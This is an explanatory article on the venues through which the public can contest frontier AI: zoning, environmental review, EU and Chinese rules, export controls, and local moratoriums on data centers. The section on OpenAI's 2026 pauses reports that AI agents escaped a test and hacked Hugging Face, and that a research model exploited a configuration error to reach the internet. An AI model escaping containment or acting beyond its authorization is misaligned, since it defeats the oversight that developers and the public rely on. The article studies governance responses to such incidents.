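# How the public can contest frontier AI development through legislatures, regulators and local government

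## How frontier AI is built and who has a say

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and training each one takes a very large amount of computing power. In most countries a company needs no public permit to train a model, but it usually needs approval for the land, electricity and often water that its data centers use. Legislatures, regulators and attorneys general also have some power over the companies. People who want frontier AI built differently, more slowly or not at all can therefore turn to several venues, meaning public bodies or procedures through which they can challenge or shape a decision. Few of these venues were created with AI in mind, and researchers and campaigners disagree about which of them matter.

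### From chips to updates

To train a frontier model, a developer first needs many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and it either buys them or rents time on them from a cloud company. Nvidia is the leading supplier of these chips. The US government restricts which chips may be exported to China, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported a bipartisan push in Congress to tighten those controls.

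The chips need a site and power. An AI data center uses far more electricity than the older kind that stores files and runs websites. In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, they use 26 percent of the state's electricity, compared with 4 percent nationally, according to Tran (2026) in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*. The developer, or a partner building for it, has to secure land, a grid connection and a way to cool the machines, which may take a lot of water. Some developers also install gas turbines on or near the site. Much of this happens before neighbors know about it, because companies often ask local officials and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, Tran reports, city, county and utility officials discussed a data center for more than a year without public notice.

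The developer then trains the model. Staff and contractors collect text, images and other data, clean it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive part, the model adjusts billions of internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts that data well. In fine-tuning, people label examples or rate answers, and the developer uses their judgments to shape the model's behavior. Pre-training is the part most affected by rules on access to computing power or data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. However, people outside a data center can't see whether it is training a new model or using an old one to answer customers' questions.

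Before a model is released, the developer's employees test it and use it, for instance to write software or help with research on the next model. Outsiders usually know little about this stage. The developer may then offer the model to everyone through an app, sell access to other businesses, restrict it to selected customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot withdraw them. After release, the developer monitors the model, corrects faults and trains it further. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones.

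### Who can order what

A town or county council decides how land may be used. It can refuse a data center, approve it with conditions on noise or water, or pass a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building a class of projects. A state environmental agency can deny or limit the permits a facility needs to pollute the air or discharge water. This power matters most where a developer wants its own turbines. The utility commission, the state body that sets electricity rates and approves utilities' contracts and power plants, can order a utility to charge data centers for the lines and generators it builds to serve them.

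A state legislature can change the powers of the state's councils and commissions, repeal a tax break, or impose duties on AI developers directly. Congress can do the same for the whole country within the limits of the Constitution. A federal agency can act only where Congress has authorized it to. For example, the Commerce Department can refuse a license to export advanced chips, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers. A state attorney general can demand documents from a company, sue it for breaking state law, and reach a settlement that binds it. A court can halt a project, strike down a law, or send a decision back to the agency that made it, but only if someone brings a case.

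Having a say before one of these bodies may mean only a chance to speak. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB, 2026) argued in *AI backlash is brewing* that companies and officials often consult communities near data centers but seldom let the answers change anything. It is more useful for an opponent to find a permission point, a step that may not lawfully proceed until a public body approves it, because that body has the authority to refuse.

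### The legal terms

**Zoning** is the local law that divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If a district's list includes data centers, the owner needs no special approval for that use. Otherwise, the owner must ask the council to rezone the land or, where the ordinance allows it, to grant a conditional-use permit, which is decided project by project, usually after a hearing and with conditions attached. In Warrenton, Virginia, the council approved an Amazon data center over local opposition, and voters removed the entire council in 2024, as Tran recounts. Replacing the councilors does not necessarily undo what they approved. Vested rights protect a project that was approved or begun before the rules changed, though each state sets its own threshold for that protection. In November 2026, voters favored new limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures,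 according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Vested rights will weaken the effect of some of those measures.

**Environmental review** requires an agency to study a project's effects before approving it. Minnesota's legislature, for example, passed a bill that would require the largest data centers to submit environmental impact statements. Under the federal law, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, an agency that has done its study properly may still approve a harmful project. A review gives opponents information and time, and grounds to sue if the agency does it poorly, but no power to veto the project.

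**Notice and comment** is the procedure by which a federal agency makes most binding rules. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and must answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can throw out a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The nearest recent example in AI policy is a weaker version of this process. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Because a policy statement is not a binding rule, the FTC could have issued it without seeking comment,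 and it has less of an obligation to answer the comments it receives.

**Standing** is the legal right to bring a case. In federal court, the person suing must usually show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Some state courts require less. In Newton County, Georgia, residents near a Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began. A resident whose well ran dry has an injury but must still show that the construction caused it. Someone three states away who fears the models Meta may train there would have much more trouble showing standing, because millions of people share that fear and closing one data center would not clearly relieve it. This partly explains why lawsuits over data centers tend to be about water, noise and procedure even when the plaintiffs worry about AI.

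**Preemption** occurs when federal law overrides state law, or state law overrides local law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. A state could not then require stricter reporting than Congress had chosen. In November Trahan proposed floor preemption instead, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force.

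### Why disputes move, and why they last

Because these bodies overlap, a group that loses before one of them can try another. Pralle (2003) defines this activity, venue shopping, as finding the decision setting "that offers the best prospects for reaching one's policy goals". She was writing in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* about Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad. The theory behind venue shopping comes from two American political scientists, Baumgartner and Jones (1991). In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, they set out to explain how powerful industries come to lose, and proposed to follow eight issues, including pesticides, tobacco and auto safety, over the twentieth century.

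They argue, roughly, that an industry and the officials who oversee it settle into a policy monopoly, a small circle, usually in a single venue, that shares one image of the issue. The image helps keep others out, because few people ask to join a discussion of a subject that looks technical and dull. Those who lose inside the circle, or never get into it, have a reason to look for allies elsewhere. A different venue may accept a different image of the issue, because its members have other duties and answer to other people. The new image draws in new participants, who bring further images and venues. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, gives the example of environmental groups that kept losing before a federal regulator in the 1960s. They went to Congress, which passed the 1969 act, and the act gave them better access to the courts. Opponents of nuclear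 power pressed their case in licensing hearings around the same time.

A local victory can also spread. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, by Baumgartner and Jones, gives the example of tobacco. Mississippi's attorney general tried new legal theories against the cigarette companies, others copied him, and the industry eventually paid hundreds of billions of dollars in a settlement. Baumgartner and Jones call this positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. They are just as clear that negative feedback is the norm in politics, with pressure from one side provoking pressure from the other and policy staying about where it was.

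Cairney notes that campaigners often find their venue by trial and error rather than by deliberate choice. Pralle, who supports the theory, also thinks the process is more complicated than most accounts suggest. Industry can shop for venues too. Technology companies failed to stop a broad AI law in Connecticut in 2026, and their trade association has been asking Congress for a single national standard.

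There is also a drawback that matters a good deal for frontier AI. A campaigner who takes a worry about AI to a utility commission has to restate it as a worry about electricity bills, because bills are what the commission regulates. If she wins, she is likely to get a remedy for bills. The commission has real power, but what it can order may be quite different from what she wanted.

Public attention does not last either. Cairney describes the cycle that the economist Anthony Downs identified in 1972, in which people become alarmed, then realize what a solution would cost, and then get bored. Baumgartner and Jones accept that attention fades but point out that the agencies and laws created at its peak outlast it. On their view, a wave of protest should be judged by whether it leaves an institution behind.

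In the advocacy coalition framework, developed by Paul Sabatier and his colleagues, an advocacy coalition is a set of groups and officials who share a policy aim and coordinate over years to reach it. Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, place such coalitions inside a policy subsystem, which is defined by a subject and a territory. Their example is California water policy. A subsystem's members include legislators, agency staff and lobbyists, as well as the researchers, journalists and judges who regularly deal with the subject.

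The framework sorts beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are about things like liberty, equality and the proper role of government, and people form most of them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply these to a whole subsystem. Secondary beliefs cover the details of a particular rule or place, and they change most easily. This helps explain how opponents sometimes agree on something small. Around Lake Tahoe, people who disagreed about whether to develop land or preserve it might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes, where erosion was severe. The same may be true of the opposition to data centers, which brings together conservative rural residents worried about land and progressive climate advocates. They can agree on a moratorium while disagreeing about most other things, possibly including AI.

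Sabatier and Weible study change over a decade or more because they expect the upper two layers to hold steady for about that long. People filter new evidence through what they already believe, and they remember defeats better than victories. Each side comes to think the other is more wicked and more powerful than it probably is, a tendency known in the framework as the devil shift. So neither side gives up, and evidence alone rarely ends the dispute. In the original version of the framework, major change required a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a swing in public opinion or a new governing coalition. Sabatier and Weible added two other routes, a shock from inside the subsystem and a negotiated agreement. The pesticide campaigns fit the timescale, since opponents needed about ten years to break the arrangements that had grown out of postwar enthusiasm.

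The midterm elections of November 2026 look like an outside shock of this kind. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Under the framework, such a shock makes major change possible but does not guarantee it. AI policy is also a young subsystem, in which beliefs may be less fixed than in water or electricity, so the decade may be too long an estimate. If it is about right, major change would probably come too late to affect the present generation of models, because developers now replace their models within months.

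### Four views of where the leverage lies

One view is that the public should contest data centers and their electricity supply. Data centers are the part of AI that people can see and local bodies can refuse. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the fights over them as a proxy for a wider argument about who controls the technology. It is unclear whether refusing a data center in one place affects the models or only moves the data center elsewhere.

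Others want laws that govern the models themselves. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, has proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such a law would address the worry directly, but it needs a legislative majority, a workable definition of which models it covers, and someone able to check that developers comply.

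A more modest position is that the public should use existing powers, such as complaints to regulators, comments on proposed rules, and investigations by attorneys general. None of these requires a new statute, and the tobacco case suggests that one determined official can accomplish a lot. But old statutes cover only the harms their drafters had in mind and any others that a court can be persuaded to include.

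The last view is that the country should settle these matters nationally, with fewer local vetoes. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that conflicting state requirements hurt small businesses most. The Trump administration has ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers. Opponents see this as an attempt to move the dispute to the level of government where industry is strongest. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

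## Which steps need a permit, for an AI model and for a power plant

How much the public can do about a frontier model depends on which steps in making it require permission. A nuclear power plant is a useful comparison because a company that wants to run one in the United States must get permission several times from the same federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most of the NRC's authority comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Other power plants need fewer approvals, so the nuclear rows below show roughly the most that US law requires of any energy project. The rows on models describe US law in late 2026 unless they name another place.

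| Stage | Is approval needed? | Who gives it? | Is the public notified and heard? | Can it be revoked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear plant:** site | Usually | State or local bodies, and the NRC if the company wants early approval | Usually both | Often, subject to vested rights |
| Environmental review | The NRC must finish it before issuing a permit | The NRC does the study | Notice, and a chance to comment | A court can set the study aside |
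| Construction permit | Yes | NRC | Notice and a hearing | Yes |
| Operating license | Yes, for up to 40 years | NRC | Notice, and a hearing if an affected person raises a specific objection | Yes, and the NRC can suspend it |
| Renewal | Yes, for up to 20 years at a time | NRC | As for the operating license | Yes |
| **Frontier model:** data center | Usually | Local council, sometimes a state environmental agency | Often, at a local hearing | Sometimes, subject to vested rights |
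| Chips | Only to export them to certain countries | Commerce Department | No | Yes |
| Training run | No, but the EU requires notice of the largest | Nobody | No | There is no approval to revoke |
| Internal use | No | Nobody | No | There is no approval to revoke |
| Release | Not in the US or EU; China requires many public services to file first | In China, the internet regulator | No hearing; the Chinese regulator publishes the filings | China can suspend a service; US and EU authorities can restrict some models |
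| Update | No new approval in the US or EU; Chinese providers must amend their filing | As for release | No | As for release |

A nuclear company has to make its case to the regulator before it may build a reactor. In January 2022 the NRC denied an application from Oklo, a reactor startup, because it had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the systems meant to prevent them. Oklo was free to apply again but could not build in the meantime.

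The NRC also keeps its authority after a plant opens. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner needed its approval to restart the plant two years later. Anyone may petition the NRC to take such action, though it rarely agrees. A company can now apply for the construction permit and operating license together, and a 2025 executive order told the agency to decide faster, so the public may have fewer chances to object in the future.

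### What European law requires of a model

The EU's AI Act regulates frontier models more closely than any American law does. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market or society, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, announced in 2022, could complete such a run in a month if each managed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

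The European Commission's official text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. According to a recital to the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), developers can know that a model will cross the threshold before training ends because they reserve computing power well in advance. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative and must publish a list of the models it has classified.

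The developer then has continuing duties, but it never has to wait for the Commission's approval. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires it to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce risks from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, through a department called the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can demand information and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may then "request" that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission's text of *Article 101* allows a fine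 for ignoring such a request of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The EU can push a model off its market, but slowly and only after the model is on sale. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. The AI Office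 has around 125 staff. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, doubts that this is anywhere near enough. Oklo's missing information kept its reactor from being built, whereas a developer that doesn't answer a question from the AI Office may face a fine while its model stays on sale.

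### The Chinese filing rule and the American gap

China comes closest to requiring permission for release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, as most general chatbots could. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two filings, one for the algorithm with the central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and one for the generative service with the regulator's provincial office. Applications built on a model that someone else has already filed go through a simpler local registration.

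By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists another 48 services for the first two months of 2026. The Measures call this filing rather than licensing, but in practice providers complete it before they launch, and Article 21 lets regulators suspend a service that breaks the rules. The regulator can therefore hold a product back. It has much less control over earlier steps, because Article 2 excludes organizations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. The assessment also deals largely with the content a service might produce for its users, and there is no public hearing where people can raise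 other concerns.

The United States has no general requirement of either kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government would vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers may decline to take part, as Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reported. Some state laws require safety plans and incident reports, and proposals in Congress would let a federal agency order a developer to stop.

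### Why the model has fewer permission points

An NRC reactor license covers the equipment that could cause an accident, but a town's approval of a data center covers the building and its noise, water use and traffic, not the AI models developed there. New York took a similar approach at the state level in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused the state's discretionary environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. According to The National Law Review, the pause does not affect local approvals or applications that were complete before the order, and its exemptions depend on a facility's main purpose, such as medical care or education. A facility that trains frontier models and one that stores company email fall under the same rule if they use the same amount of power.

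The computing done in a data center can also change without a new hearing. Many data centers have tenants, and a tenant can leave or put its machines to a different use. Zoning approval generally stays with the land, so it also covers the next tenant. A council could try to forbid AI training as a condition of approval, but it would have trouble telling training from ordinary use, and the developer would probably argue in court that zoning law gives the council no authority over software.

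A developer can also move a training run partway through by copying the unfinished model's files to another site with enough of the right chips. The month-long run on 10,000 chips described above would need roughly 15 megawatts, including cooling, which is well below New York's limit. The newest frontier models need far more power, and few sites have enough linked chips, so moving one could be slow and expensive. A nuclear plant can't be moved, so if the NRC refuses a site, the company has to start again elsewhere and usually loses years of work.

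An application to build a nuclear plant is public, so people who live nearby can read it before construction begins. There is no equivalent application for training an AI model. The EU's notification duty comes closest, but the notification goes to the Commission, and the public learns of the model when the Commission adds it to the published list or the company announces it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a rule lets the state see from what it lets an affected person challenge. The paper examines how American states govern the AI that state agencies use, and it found that in North Carolina duties to record those systems were already in force while specific rights to contest them remained advisory. The EU's duty likewise informs a regulator but gives nobody else a way to object to the training run, although the AI Office now accepts complaints.

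European law is most uncertain about a developer's own use of a model before its release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 of the Act covers risks from a model's development, and developers must notify the European Commission of a model they are still training. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service the company sells, or if it affects people's rights. A developer whose unreleased model writes the code for its public chatbot might meet that test, but no court has ruled on it.

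An AI model has no operating license to revoke, so if the US government decides that a released model is dangerous, it has to find another law that applies. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as release. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer rather than try to sort people by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

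An American agency can therefore take a model away from the public within a day, but the public had no part in the decision and Anthropic had little. The company said the government was worried about a narrow way around the model's safeguards and had given it no detailed evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from notice and comment and from the usual court review. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by July 1 without ever explaining them, and that the controls followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In its statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

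Export controls are also a poor substitute for a license because they are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, and a model that is dangerous in foreign hands may be just as dangerous in American ones. The order cut off American users too only because Anthropic could not readily separate them from foreign users. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

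### Who stopped OpenAI's training

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 and then shelved a model, so its case is a good test of who has authority over these steps. In July its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the decision as the company's own. According to OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra*, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

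The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1 and told the public on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The owner of Peach Bottom, by contrast, needed a regulator's approval to restart its reactors.

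Late in September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Press accounts describe this and both pauses as the company's decisions and mention no order from a public body. However, when OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could halt a release. Whether the committee used that power in September is not publicly known.

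A public body in the United States probably could not have ordered any of this directly. No federal statute gives an agency the power to halt a training run because it is unsafe. The Commerce Department could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from a model, as it did at Anthropic, and that might have slowed the work. A court could have issued an injunction, but only after someone with standing showed that OpenAI was breaking an existing law. OpenAI also needed no approval to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so there was no application for an agency to refuse.

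The European Commission had a somewhat better claim. It opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both companies had already handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament think the law as written leaves Europeans unprotected at this stage.

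Even if the Commission is right, its authority over a model still in testing would begin only after the escape. It would also have had to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern before it could request measures to reduce the risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall only make sense for a model that is already on the market. The Commission might argue that suspending a training run reduces risk, but the computers are in another country, and OpenAI could contest the argument in court. A two-week pause would have been over by then. China's filing rule would not have applied either, since neither pause involved a service offered to the Chinese public.

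Requiring a license would add a public decision about when an AI company may restart a system, without limiting the company's power to stop it. Nuclear operators, who are licensed, can shut down a reactor without asking anyone. Leaving the first decision to the company has some merit, because OpenAI could see what its agents were doing and stop them without waiting for a hearing, while a regulator would have needed time to learn what had happened. In October 2026, however, OpenAI also decided alone when to start again. A developer that risked losing a license might be slower to admit an escape, but nuclear operators report faults to the agency that licenses them because the law requires it.

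## The case for fighting data centers through town councils and ballots

When OpenAI restarted its training in October 2026, there was no application for a public body to refuse. But a developer who wants to build a data center on farmland often has to apply to the town council, which can say no. Some campaigners conclude that data centers are the one part of AI that residents can turn down, and that the public should start there.

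Astra Taylor, a writer and co-founder of the Debt Collective, a union of debtors, made the case for fighting data centers locally in a May 2026 Guardian article with the environmental organizer Saul Levin. She explained their reasoning in the Democracy Now! interview *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. Taylor wants democratic control over AI but thinks people need leverage to get it. Someone without millions of dollars or direct access to the president has almost no influence over what a company trains. A data center gives opponents a place to meet and a decision to influence. She calls data centers "local chokepoints" and hopes the movement around them will push the Democratic Party toward regulating AI and guaranteeing jobs. Her argument depends on opponents staying organized after a data center fight, even if blocking that data center doesn't slow AI down.

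*Local Interventions* is a guide for local governments from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The institute accepts that state law or local politics will prevent some towns from banning data centers. It advises those towns to adopt plans for water, energy, noise and public health, so that a council has written grounds for rejecting a project that doesn't fit them. It also wants lawmakers to regulate data centers and AI together, because a well-run data center could still serve a harmful technology.

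In December 2025 more than 200 organizations, including faith groups in Florida and Louisiana and physicians in Texas, called for a national moratorium on new data centers, according to Ruddock (2025) in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*. Only Congress could impose a national moratorium. Ruddock also supports local moratoriums, arguing that even a short one gives a town time to work out lasting rules.

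Some critics who also distrust the AI companies think data centers are the wrong target. Holly Buck, a professor at the University at Buffalo, wrote in the socialist magazine Jacobin that a moratorium would push data centers toward places with weaker protections and would probably concentrate wealth further. She would regulate AI as a public utility. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that the focus on buildings hides the larger problem of the companies' political and financial power. In The New Republic's *Transcript*, Taylor replied to people who call the strategy "whack-a-mole" that these fights bring together people who vote differently and would otherwise never meet. That is a reasonable answer to Schneier and Sanders, since a proposed data center will probably draw more people to a town hall than a lecture on market power would. It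 is a weaker answer to Buck, because a project that leaves a well-organized town may move to a poorly organized one.

### How a town can refuse a data center

A council's simplest option is to leave its zoning as it is. If the zoning doesn't allow a data center, the developer applies to change it, a planning board usually holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council votes. Courts tend to give councils wide discretion because rezoning is a kind of lawmaking and no owner has a right to it. In July 2026 the council of Elk River, Minnesota, rejected an ordinance change that two developers needed to turn an industrial building into a data center, according to MPR News' *Elk River rejects changing rules to allow data centers* (2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels for data centers, and about 80 percent voted against all four, as Evans reported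 in *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). A council doesn't have this option if the site already has industrial zoning and the town treats a data center as an ordinary industrial use.

To close that gap, a town can amend its ordinance to require a conditional-use permit for every data center. The AI Now Institute considers this the most important step, especially for places that have no data centers yet. The zoning board generally has to approve a project that meets the ordinance's standards, so residents may accomplish more by helping to write those standards than by speaking at the hearing. The board can revoke the permit if the operator breaks its conditions.

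The institute is much less enthusiastic about community benefits agreements, which are contracts in which a developer promises a community things like money or jobs. Each agreement covers a single project, and the few residents who negotiate it may trade away the objections of everyone else.

A moratorium, often for six or twelve months, gives a town time to write these rules. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, found that many places using moratoriums had no rules specific to data centers. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted one for a year, partly to see how a project next door turned out. A local utility can also temporarily stop offering service to data centers. The water and sewer authority around Ypsilanti, Michigan, did this for a year, which blocked a data center that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory were developing.

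By December 2025, towns or counties in at least 14 states had moratoriums, according to Ruddock. Prince George's County, Maryland, passed a six-month moratorium after Taylor Frazier McCollum, who lives a mile from a proposed site, started a petition that drew more than 20,000 signatures. She has since told neighbors that the fight isn't over. When a moratorium expires, the developer can apply again. If the council hasn't written new rules by then, the old rules still apply.

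Residents can sometimes bypass the council. In an initiative, they draft a law and collect enough signatures to put it to a vote. In a referendum, they ask voters to overturn a measure the council has just passed. State law and the town's charter determine whether residents can use either one and how many signatures each requires.

In Ohio, it can take few signatures to put a data center ban on a city's ballot. A petition to amend a city's charter needs signatures from 10 percent of its electors, and in 2026 five residents of Trenton argued that this meant 10 percent of the people who had voted in the last general election. Only 1,277 had voted, so by that count they needed 128 signatures, compared with about 820 if all 8,197 registered voters were counted. The residents had 336 valid signatures, but the city council refused to put their measure on the ballot. The state supreme court ordered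 the city to hold the vote, as Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reported. Because few people vote in local elections in odd-numbered years, a charter petition may need signatures from less than 2 percent of registered voters.

A statewide ban is far harder to get onto the ballot. Organizers of an Ohio constitutional amendment had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half the state's counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). They missed the 2026 deadline and are now aiming for 2027. Meanwhile, some of their volunteers turned to petitions in single towns.

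Councils can make a referendum difficult. In Ohio, an emergency ordinance takes effect immediately, and residents usually can't force a referendum on it. The village council of Ashville declared an emergency when it accepted preliminary terms from the developer EdgeConneX, including an exemption from the village's moratorium. It cited the usual grounds of public peace, health and safety, and also the need to avoid unnecessary delay to the project. Residents petitioned anyway, and the Ohio Supreme Court ordered the village to send their petition to the county board of elections, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*.

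Residents can also sue to void a council's vote if officials skipped a required step. State laws generally require a council to announce a hearing in advance, often by publishing a notice and writing to nearby owners, and to do its business in public. In Festus, Missouri, opponents of a $6 billion data center filed a 12-count suit after the council approved a development agreement. According to Development Docket's *Data Centers Are Now a Midterm Election Issue* (2026), they alleged breaches of the state's open-meetings law and spot zoning (giving one parcel special treatment that its surroundings don't justify). If they win on procedure, the council can probably correct the mistake and vote again, but the outcome could change because Festus voters have since removed all four council members who were up for election.

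When officials have to repeat a decision, opponents can win changes to a project even if they don't stop it for good, as a case in Chile shows. In February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly revoked Google's permit for a $200 million data center in the district of Cerrillos, because the review had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google said later that year that it would start the process over with an air-cooled design, which would need less water. Water is also the main complaint in Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, where data centers draw on local wetlands to cool their machines, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture*.

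### What residents know, and when

All of these tools have deadlines, so it matters when residents first hear about a project. A developer typically approaches a city's economic development staff first and asks them to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which may cover the name of the company that will use the site and how much water and power it needs. The two sides then discuss land and utilities in private. The public's time to respond generally starts only when the developer files an application, and it may last only weeks.

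In October 2023, five city officials in Farmington, Minnesota, signed an agreement not to share anything the developer Tract considered confidential, including discussions of utility capacity, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn’t get answers about a proposed data center* (2025). More than six months passed before residents learned that Tract was planning a dozen buildings as close as 250 feet to their homes. Ruddock reports that Amazon's plans in Tucson, Arizona, stayed secret for over a year, and that residents found out only weeks before a public meeting where county officials voted to rezone the land. Taylor says that in some places much of the city council doesn't know about a deal either.

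Farmington's economic development director called such agreements fairly common. They let a developer compare sites and negotiate for land before the news gets out, and sellers would presumably ask for more if they knew who was buying. That is a fair reason to hide a buyer's name for a while, but it is harder to see why the secrecy should cover water use. When a newspaper in The Dalles, Oregon, asked how much water Google's existing data centers used, the city, which had signed an agreement with Google, went to court to keep the answer secret. It is also doubtful that these agreements can always keep information secret. Don Gemberling, of the Minnesota Coalition on Government Information, points out that government data in his state is public unless a statute or federal law protects it, so a contract alone cannot make it secret.

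### Upper Sandusky and Harwood

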